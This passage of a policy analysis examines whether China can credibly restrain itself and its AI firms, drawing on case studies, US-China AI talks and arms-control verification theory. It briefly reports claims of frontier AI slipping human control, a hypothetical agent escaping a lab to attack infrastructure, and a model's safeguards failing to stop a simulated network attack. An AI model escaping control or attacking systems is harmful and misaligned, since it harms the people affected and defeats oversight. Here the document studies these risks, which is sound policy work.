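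Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in two months. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that miners had stayed in China and hidden their locations, then grown less careful after the first wave of enforcement. The earlier figure of zero was therefore probably wrong. Covert mining continued, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that China was again the third-largest mining country, with about 14% of the total according to the industry tracker Hashrate Index.

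Some offenders worked for the state. In November 2021 China's planning agency announced a drive against cryptocurrency mining at state-owned organisations. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former senior official in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for taking bribes and for abusing his power to support a mining company. Beijing was willing to punish such people severely, but enforcement still depended on detecting them.

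The ban crippled China's world-leading Bitcoin mining industry, but a substantial part of it survived or came back. A frontier training run would be harder to hide than a Bitcoin mine, because miners can scatter their machines across many small sites while a training run needs thousands of chips working closely together. That may not hold if the government itself wanted to hide the training run.

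### Gene editing after He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese rules from 2003 already barred fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos intended for pregnancy, but carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

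China then tightened the law. Since March 2021, a criminal provision has applied to anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, and the worst cases carry up to seven years in prison. The civil code that took effect the same year requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. In 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines that ruled out clinical research on heritable editing for the time being.

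According to China's official account, He Jiankui acted alone. Provincial investigators said in January 2019 that he had deliberately evaded supervision, raised the money himself and used a forged ethics review in pursuit of fame. STAT, an American medical news site, later reported on documents suggesting that three government institutions, including the science ministry, might have funded part of the work. If so, officials either didn't notice what they were funding or noticed and did nothing.

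The state gave up little under the new rules. They still allow laboratory research on embryos and treatments that do not affect a patient's descendants, which matter far more to China's biotechnology industry than edited babies do. No Chinese ministry had a military or commercial plan that depended on edited babies. The scandal had also embarrassed the government abroad, so the rules served its interests.

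No second Chinese case is known, though outsiders would struggle to find one. They learned of the first mainly because He Jiankui wanted publicity. Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, warned in 2023 that new Chinese ethics rules did not adequately cover private companies. The lack of known breaches is therefore only moderate evidence that the rules work.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

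At the White House on 25 September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help its own companies. This was a promise about the state's own behaviour, and keeping it could mean giving up an advantage, because American officials believed that stolen designs had saved Chinese firms years of research. The United States had charged five PLA officers with such thefts in 2014 and was threatening sanctions just before the visit.

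Chinese hacking of American companies did fall. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that the breaches it attributed to groups based in China had dropped by about 90% in two years. Most people who cite this figure as a success for the pledge don't mention that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two leaders met. FireEye's explanations included the American charges, the threat of sanctions and Xi's reorganisation of the PLA. Some hackers may also have become better at avoiding detection.

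American officials later said China had broken the agreement. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said in November 2018 that China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men with acting in association with the Ministry of State Security to hack technology companies and their service providers. By then much of the hacking had moved from the PLA to that ministry.

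China denies this. Its foreign ministry accused the United States of fabricating the 2018 charges and said that China had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets. Chinese officials also call the United States the world's most active hacker. The American evidence is detailed, but it comes from a rival government and no neutral body has ruled on it. It is still more plausible that the thefts resumed with state support, because security companies in several countries traced the same group's attacks to China.

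Military-civil fusion also makes this promise harder to judge. The agreement did not cover espionage for national security. A stolen jet engine design could help both a commercial aircraft maker and the air force, so China could treat the theft as national security espionage while a Chinese company used the design. An agreement that banned only commercial or only military uses of AI would have the same weakness.

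In 2015 China could avoid sanctions by cooperating. By late 2018 the United States had already put tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods, partly over technology theft, so China also had less to gain from further restraint on hacking.

### Xi's statement on the Spratly Islands

On the same visit, Xi told reporters that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs and islets in the South China Sea that several countries claim. China had been building artificial islands there, with runways long enough for military aircraft.

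In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of a Washington think tank, published satellite images showing what appeared to be anti-aircraft guns and other close-range defences on all seven of China's outposts. According to American intelligence reports that reached the press in May 2018, China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them. The admiral in charge of US forces in the region said in 2022 that China had fully militarised at least those three.

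The Chinese government rejects the charge that it broke its word. It says the islands are Chinese territory, that every country may build defences on its own land, and that the United States militarised the sea with its naval patrols. In 2016 the defence ministry compared its weapons to a slingshot someone prepares when a stranger swaggers outside their front door.

The wording partly supports this defence. Xi described an intention, left "militarization" undefined and signed nothing. Stapleton Roy, a former American ambassador to Beijing, has argued that Xi was offering a mutual arrangement and that Washington responded by sending more patrols. A US destroyer did sail past one of the artificial islands a month after the speech. But missiles that can sink ships far from shore are hard to reconcile with any ordinary meaning of Xi's words, and foreigners who relied on his statement were wrong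 to do so.

The case is also a warning against relying on verification alone. Outsiders could watch the construction almost in real time, but China kept building. The bases gave it a lasting military advantage. The United States responded mainly with patrols and criticism, and later with export restrictions on some of the construction companies.

### The nuclear test moratorium

China exploded a nuclear device at its Lop Nur test site on 29 July 1996 and announced that it would stop testing from the next day. In September it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, so it has never entered into force.

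With this restraint, China accepted a permanent military disadvantage in test data, since it had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. China reduced this disadvantage by continuing to test after the United States and Russia had stopped. It ran six tests from 1994 to 1996, apparently to finish a new generation of warheads.

The nuclear test ban treaty's organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect a blast of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. But a country can muffle a smaller explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

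The American allegations concern small nuclear tests. In 2020 the State Department cited a high level of activity at Lop Nur and a lack of openness as reasons for concern, but did not identify an explosion. In February 2026 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly conducted nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used muffling to hide its testing.

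The Vienna organisation said its network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level at which it can reliably identify a nuclear test, and it could not determine their cause. China called the allegation false, said it had kept its moratorium, and accused Washington of looking for an excuse to resume testing. A few months earlier, President Trump had called for American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries.

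China has therefore almost certainly kept the moratorium on large tests for 30 years, but its behaviour below the detection threshold is uncertain. The record is consistent with full compliance or with cheating only where China expected to escape notice. Even in the second case, the moratorium would still have been useful to other countries, because very small tests help less in developing new weapons than full-scale ones.

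The promise had several advantages over the two from 2015. Other nuclear powers were also refraining from tests, the treaty banned every nuclear explosion whatever its purpose, and a large test would have given those powers a reason to resume their own. China also already had working warheads. A limit on frontier AI would lack that last advantage if Chinese leaders believed the decisive systems had not yet been built.

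### Moonshot's hacking data

Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company cut this material from both the training data and the simulated environments in which the model practised tasks, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

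Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test in which models find and exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

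The cuts reduced the new model's improvement over its predecessor from 57.2 points to 47.7, so Moonshot kept about 83% of the gain. The released model fails 19% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the uncut version, and that difference could matter in a long attack where every step has to work. Moonshot still released a model that is far better at hacking than its predecessor.

The developer gave up little commercially. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The developer mainly gave up the chance to publish the open model with the highest score on its own hacking test. That ranking might have attracted some security companies, but also a lot of unwelcome attention.

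Moonshot probably made the choice itself. No government order has become public. China had published draft export controls on AI hacking tools a week before the announcement, but Moonshot must have decided what to leave out before or during training, probably before the draft was published. Officials were also reassuring the industry at the time. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster, which said AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual".

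Other Chinese labs handled the same danger differently, which is further evidence that the labs were not all following a single instruction from above. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In December, DeepSeek published a policy that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control, and sorts its unreleased models into three risk levels, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy also restricts the open release of some weights.

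The state could still have had an indirect influence. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing can stop a release by legal or other means, and so must have judged the risks of earlier open models acceptable. Webster also thinks cyber threats to China's own interests could change that judgement. A lab that wants to keep publishing its weights therefore has a reason to act before officials do. Moonshot also had reason to consider foreign opinion, since the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

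Outsiders can check only part of this. Moonshot published the weights in November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports, so anyone with enough computing power can test the released model. American and British government testers had already evaluated Kimi K3. NIST reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Nobody outside Moonshot can run the uncut version of K3.1 Pro, so estimates of how much capability the company gave up depend on its own figures.

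Fusion most affects that uncut version, which Moonshot had to train to make the comparison. If the company kept a copy, an intelligence agency could ask for it under the National Intelligence Law. A PLA unit could also retrain the public weights on its own hacking material. Moonshot limited what it gave to criminals and foreign users, but this did not require the party-state to give up anything.

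### Firms compared with the state

| Case | Who gave something up | Did the state gain from the restricted activity? | Could outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform campaign | Companies and shareholders | Yes, but regulators also gained by limiting it | Yes | Companies complied; leaders eased off after about two years |
| Mining ban | Miners | A little, mostly locally | Partly, from network data | Industry shrank sharply; covert mining continued |
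| Gene-editing rules | Scientists and clinics | Very little | Hardly | No known repeat |
| Commercial hacking pledge | The state | Yes | Slowly, from traces of attacks | Hacking fell, then resumed by American accounts |
| Spratly statement | The state | Yes | Yes, by satellite | China armed the islands |
| Test moratorium | The state | Yes | Yes, for larger explosions | No confirmed test since 1996 |
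| Kimi K3.1 Pro | A company, probably by choice | Potentially | Only the released model | Moonshot published a weaker hacker |

In these cases, the party-state has restrained firms more reliably than itself. All three restrictions on firms had a large effect, though one later weakened and another was partly evaded. Of the three promises about the state's own conduct, only the moratorium has clearly lasted.

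Six cases are weak evidence, however. Suppose the moratorium and all three cases involving firms count as successes. If those four successes had fallen at random among the six cases, there would still be a one in five chance that they included all three firm cases. The difference between the firm cases and the others would be even smaller if the mining ban counted as a failure because of the covert mining.

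The sample is also hand-picked, and famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary behaviour because kept promises rarely make the news. China's record of self-restraint would look better if the sample included its acceptance of international chemical weapons inspections, and worse if it included its treatment of Hong Kong, which it had promised a high degree of autonomy until 2047.

The cases differ in more than who gave something up. The government could punish firms that disobeyed its orders, but foreigners mostly could not punish the state for breaking its promises. The state's promises also concerned military power or rivalry with the United States, and two of them came from the same visit in 2015, when Xi wanted to avoid a quarrel. Any of these differences might explain the results.

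The moratorium shows that the party-state can limit itself in a field as sensitive as nuclear weapons. It outlasted the other two promises at a time when rivals were also holding back and a serious breach would have been visible and damaging to China. This fits the theory of credible commitment, but it supports the theory less than it seems to, because nobody measured in advance what China would gain or suffer by breaking each promise. In hindsight, it is easy to conclude that the gain must have been small wherever China kept its word.

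A limit on frontier AI training would begin with orders to companies, as the platform campaign and the mining ban did. It would also require Beijing to make its companies give up something the PLA wants, and neither those cases nor the gene-editing case shows Beijing doing that. The PLA had no great need for Ant's consumer loans, Bitcoin mines or gene-edited babies.

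## What China has said and agreed about frontier AI since 2024

Since 2024 China's leaders have said more and more often that humans must keep control of AI, but they have agreed to very little that would limit it. Most of their statements are speeches and essays, which Beijing can drop without breaking a promise. China has also reached one understanding with the United States about nuclear weapons and agreed to two procedures for talking, but none of these statements or agreements would restrain AI development.

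| Kind of statement | Example | What it would restrain | What holds China to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed procedure | AI dialogue (May 2026), incident channel (September 2026) | Nothing, since the governments only have to talk | A missed meeting would be obvious, but an unreported incident might not |
| Understanding that both sides recorded | Human control of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | The state, on one decision | Reputation and self-interest |
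| Understanding that only Washington describes | Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | The state | Almost nothing |
| Leader's speech | Xi in Shanghai (July 2026) | Mostly firms | Officials at home treat it as guidance |
| Essay | The Party journal *Qiushi* and the state security minister (autumn 2026) | Nothing directly | Nothing |

### The nuclear understanding

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of mid-2026. The leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. In October 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV News (央视新闻) repeated both points in *中美AI “拐点”？*, which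 suggests that Beijing still stands by them under a different American president.

China probably gave up very little by agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither country made its policy depend on the other's. In their view, the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each side already favoured. Few leaders want a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war, and Xi has less reason than most to want this because he has concentrated military command in his own hands. The promise is easy to believe because China would gain almost nothing by breaking it.

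The Lima understanding is also narrow. AI could still recommend a response or interpret the early-warning data that leaders see, and a leader with ten minutes to decide might accept the recommendation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun would rather add detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, and bring in Britain, France and Russia. The understanding has no such rules, and no way for either side to verify the other's compliance.

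### Autonomous weapons and the military AI summits

At United Nations talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Under its narrow definition, such a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without any human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that chose and attacked its own targets would fall outside this definition if its operator could call it back.

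A ban with that definition would hardly restrain China, because few armies want a weapon they cannot switch off. A second Chinese paper, in 2022, used the same features to define "unacceptable" weapons and treated other autonomous weapons as acceptable if humans control them. China has at least accepted the idea of a legally binding ban, which the United States has long resisted.

China has been less willing to sign broader principles at the international summits on responsible military AI. It joined a general call to action at The Hague in 2023, but did not join the roughly 60 countries that endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. The blueprint included human control over nuclear weapons, which Xi accepted in Lima two months later, so that clause was probably not the obstacle. Beijing may have objected to the rest of the text, which covered many more military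 uses of AI, or preferred to deal with Washington directly. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not.

Chinese officials still speak about military AI in general terms. The Straits Times reports that Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments in September 2026 to approach military AI cautiously, to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. CCTV's October report warned of the dangers, but all its examples of military AI were American. In one, an intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and US forces then prepared to board the ship. The PLA has also advertised for AI to support intelligence and command decisions, and could make similar mistakes.

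### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society noted in mid-2026 that the US government had issued no matching statement.

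The United States and China described the purpose of the talks differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists. That aim would restrain firms and their customers but neither government. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of checking the brakes before setting off. The official Chinese announcement gave no agenda.

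Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about four months. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent in New York for trade talks, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. The commerce ministry later called that discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

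A few days later Xi visited Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The channel could help if an AI agent escaped from a Chinese lab and attacked an American power company, because a quick warning might stop Washington from treating the attack as deliberate. But the channel does not require either country to prevent such an accident, and the government responsible can still choose whether to report it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

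Even the channel's existence is uncertain. The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd told CCTV in the autumn that he understood it was already running. But on 10 November Bessent still described it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight. It is unclear whether the November session took place.

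American experts disagree about what the talks should aim for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an analyst of the Chinese technology industry, thinks the governments could define red lines for cyberattacks, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both goals premature and want experts to share testing methods without trading concessions. Of the three proposals, theirs is the most likely to survive a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, but it would not restrain either country.

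### Who sits at the table

The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. Other Chinese delegates reportedly came from the Party's foreign affairs office, the science ministry, the planning agency, the CAC and MIIT. MacCarthy and Schonander think that American technical experts met Chinese political officials, and that the talks drifted into politics and trade as a result. Asia Society says instead that both sides relied on generalists.

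By September 2026 the AI talks had moved to economic officials, including He Lifeng, who outranks any industry regulator but has no authority over the PLA. Asia Society counts the PLA among the Chinese bodies with a stake in AI, along with the intelligence and police ministries. Yet public accounts of the talks do not name any PLA officer as a participant.

At the Washington summit, the governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If a PLA drone misidentified a target because of a software fault, the warning might belong in the military channel, the AI channel or both. The governments have not explained how they would divide such cases.

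The PLA's absence may be deliberate, or it may only reflect who was running the trade talks. The American side has a similar problem, since the Treasury has little experience with AI and no authority over the Pentagon. Asia Society also warns that neither country has a single institution that can both test frontier models and make binding decisions about them. China in particular has no body with clear authority to assess frontier AI risks.

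Xi can bridge the gap on the Chinese side because he leads both the Party and the Central Military Commission, so a Chinese promise about military AI would have to come from him. Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee who works closely with Xi, attended the Washington talks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language record. MacCarthy and Schonander had earlier reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai to the AI dialogue. His presence would give the dialogue more authority, but not more technical expertise.

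Including the AI dialogue in the trade talks creates another difficulty. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep AI safety separate from export controls, so that neither side can use one to bargain over the other. That will be hard if the same two officials handle AI, tariffs and rare earths in the same week. A concession on AI made in exchange for chips might also end if the trade deal did.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

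Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Trump said they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, according to an American press report quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). He did not explain what the guardrails would be. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that he had also rejected global regulation of AI during the visit.

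Bessent was more specific, but he described the agreement in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later in the same interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

A rule covering every military decision would seriously restrain both armies, because it would forbid drones from selecting targets on their own. If the rule covered only the launch of major operations, a general could approve an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. That narrower rule would restrain almost nothing, since no army is known to want software that starts wars by itself.

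China's own account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has even less on AI, with only one sentence on the subject. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or military decisions, and it attributes no remark on AI to Trump. It reports that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but on AI it reports only what Xi said they should do.

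Chinese summit records are usually short, so an omission does not prove that the leaders agreed to nothing. They may have agreed in private, with Beijing preferring not to put a limit on the PLA in writing. But China did record the Lima understanding, including the part about military AI, so its usual brevity is a less convincing explanation for this omission.

American accounts of what Xi accepts also warrant caution. In September the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Eight weeks later Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence". Xi may have been polite about Trump's favourite term without adopting it, and something similar could have happened with military decisions. Bessent also had a motive to describe the talks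 favourably, since he presented the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements.

Most likely, Xi repeated his usual line about human control and the Americans applied it to military decisions. If so, the two governments have no shared text that either could accuse the other of breaking. There was no shared text behind Xi's 2015 remark about the Spratly Islands either, although that remark was at least on the record.

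### Xi's speech and the Qiushi essay

Xi himself used the phrase "always under human control" in his speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. Xiao reports that he also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, along with measures against misuse. These are mostly restraints on firms and users. The phrase could in principle apply to the PLA or to a dangerous training run, but Xi did not say that it did. The other three parts of the speech were about open innovation, exchange between civilisations and global governance.

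On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a much more alarming text online under the byline Qing Yuan. Its title translates as "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance". Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free from human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which might even threaten human survival.

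An intelligence explosion usually means AI improving itself faster and faster. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a burst of intelligence. The danger Qing Yuan describes is the same under either reading. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called Qing Yuan's description the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

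China's official safety frameworks had already described AI that escapes control. The essay went further by claiming that the first signs have already appeared, and it ran in a journal that officials across the Party read. The warning was deliberate, since the journal's website reissued the opening part of the essay on 27 November with the sentence about human survival intact.

That sentence is a small part of the essay, however, and comes at the end of a paragraph about cross-border risks, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military AI. Qing Yuan says that armies are deploying autonomous platforms faster, that AI shortens the time for decisions, and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. The essay does not mention the PLA. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can manage these dangers alone.

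The proposed remedies are mild for a threat to human survival. Qing Yuan recommends better safety technology, legal and warning systems, and safety red lines, but does not say what the red lines should be. The essay says industry should keep "reasonable" room to experiment and each country should choose its own way of regulating. It recommends that countries first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and move to harder ones as trust grows. It also calls for long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons. The essay, which closes by urging readers to harness AI, does not propose slowing development, capping training runs or inspecting military laboratories.

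Starting with easy subjects, such as a joint flood-warning project, is a reasonable way to build trust, and a journal essay need not contain a draft treaty. But this approach is slow if frontier models are already slipping out of control.

Qing Yuan also spends much of the essay complaining about the United States, without naming it. He or she writes that "individual countries" have repeatedly imposed export controls, formed exclusive clubs and treated AI as a security weapon, and blames these actions for the lack of progress on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The essay adds that incompatible rules on reporting software flaws delayed the response to several incidents in 2026. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to China, whose 2021 regulation stops researchers from sharing unpublished flaws with most foreigners.

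### The minister and the Global Times

Two months earlier, Chinese officials and state media had sounded different. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay warning that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical information systems. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke, reports that Chen did not mention human extinction. His main worry was that deepfakes and influence operations would damage social stability, followed by cyber threats to sensitive data.

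Chen was writing about *anquan* mainly in the sense of security against enemies. The natural response to threats from enemies is stronger Chinese AI and better defences, and limiting Chinese development could look like a mistake. A security minister can be expected to write this way, so the essay does not show that Chen rejects the possibility of losing control of AI. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with long-standing ties to Chen's ministry, had warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

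That month, the Global Times, a tabloid under the Party's main newspaper, also attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic, in the words of a Straits Times headline. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on chip sales to China, which gave Chinese readers some grounds to suspect that its appeal for everyone to slow down was a plan to keep China behind.

The attack does not strictly contradict the *Qiushi* essay, since someone can believe that AI threatens humanity and still distrust an American company's solution. But within ten weeks, Chinese state outlets published both a warning about extinction and an attack on slowing down AI, and officials have not backed an alternative remedy of comparable scale.

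Chinese media sometimes print the case for slowing the AI race. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), an interview published by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), the AI policy expert Nicolas Miailhe says that the race has to slow and that China and the United States would need to agree on this. Miailhe is a foreigner and was speaking at a conference in China, so the interview is weak evidence of official policy. But its publication suggests that censors do not forbid the idea, at least when a slowdown would bind both countries.

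### Alarm, diplomacy or a bid to slow the leader

The argument that Beijing is really alarmed rests on its repeating the warnings in Chinese, for Chinese readers. Miailhe says that a third version of the safety framework, published in September 2026, again covers loss of control. If Beijing wanted only to impress foreigners, it would have little reason to publish the warning in a journal that Party officials read. The argument is weakened by the fact that nobody in authority has proposed a measure that would require the state to give anything up.

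Diplomacy explains other parts of the essay better. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large models and 91% of venture investment in AI, then argues that developing countries deserve a real say in the rules. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July and wants those countries to join. The essay also appeared just before Xi met Trump, which fits this reading. According to jacquesthibs, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

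A third suspicion is that Beijing talks about extinction to slow the United States down. China trails in computing power, and Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". He had a reason to stress the gap because he was defending American chip controls, but few outside experts doubt that one exists.

How much China would give up under a limit depends on where the limit is set. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American labs can do training runs of up to size 10 and Chinese labs up to size 4.

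| Limit | Largest American run | Largest Chinese run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 |
| Cap at 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Cap at 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Freeze at present levels | 10 | 4, with no chance to catch up |

A cap at 5 would not constrain China at first, but it would halve the largest American run. A government that wanted to slow the leader would ask for something like this, and China has not. The *Global Times* attacked the Americans who came closest to asking for it. *Qiushi* calls on Washington to end export controls, which would help China catch up without slowing anyone.

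The evidence therefore fits a mix of the first two readings better than the third. Some influential people in the Party seem to be worried about losing control of AI, and the Party's writers have fitted that worry into an older argument against American technology policy. The worry has not yet led the leadership to accept a limit on the labs or the PLA. Beijing may believe it can still catch up, or it may not want to create a precedent for restricting its own military.

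China could quickly change its position and call for a cap on training. Such a call would need careful scrutiny because, while Trump rejects global regulation, Beijing could propose a cap knowing that Washington would refuse, and gain credit abroad without having to limit its own labs. The proposal would be much more convincing if the cap were low enough to stop a training run that Chinese labs were about to start.

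## Checking compliance when civilian and military AI share models and chips

If Beijing proposed a cap low enough to stop a Chinese training run, other governments would still have to check that the run had stopped. Military-civil fusion makes this harder in two ways. The PLA and a commercial lab can use the same model on the same chips, so an inspector who finds both doesn't know who is using them or why. When military work moves into a commercial data centre, an inspector checking the lab may also see things the PLA wants to hide.

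### The inspector as spy

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals rarely limit their weapons mainly because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain the rarity, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections. Inspections have to be thorough enough that they would probably detect cheating, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the information, in an attack or an arms build-up, than by keeping the deal.

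In their model, each requirement sets a limit on τ, the chance that monitoring detects a secret violation in a given period. This chance must be above some minimum to deter cheating and below some maximum to keep the inspected state secure. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection works, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the minimum level of inspection needed at a purely commercial data centre is 0.5 and the maximum tolerated is 0.8. Any level in between is acceptable. Then a PLA unit becomes a customer. Military secrecy could now conceal a forbidden job, so inspectors need a closer look and the minimum rises to 0.7. Each inspection also reveals more, so the maximum falls to 0.6. No level now satisfies both limits, so a deal is impossible even though neither government has become less sincere.

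In the model, the two sides can always reach a deal if inspection reveals only whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. An inspection method that reveals less about other matters can therefore be as valuable as one that detects more cheating.

The two requirements conflicted in Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which contributed to the war in 2003. If China kept inspectors out of a data centre, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was hiding a violation or protecting other secrets.

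Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse for a state that controls the press and keeps the relevant sites in military hands, because inspectors there would reveal more that rivals did not already know. China controls its press, but companies own many of its AI data centres, which should make inspection easier to accept. Military-civil fusion reduces that advantage when it brings military work into those data centres.

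### Where frontier AI falls

Arms control scholars have since identified two properties of dual-use technology that affect this dilemma. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, closer inspection reveals more secrets.

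| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: limits without inspections | Warships between the world wars: limits that rivals checked through intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: limits with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970: repeated talks failed |

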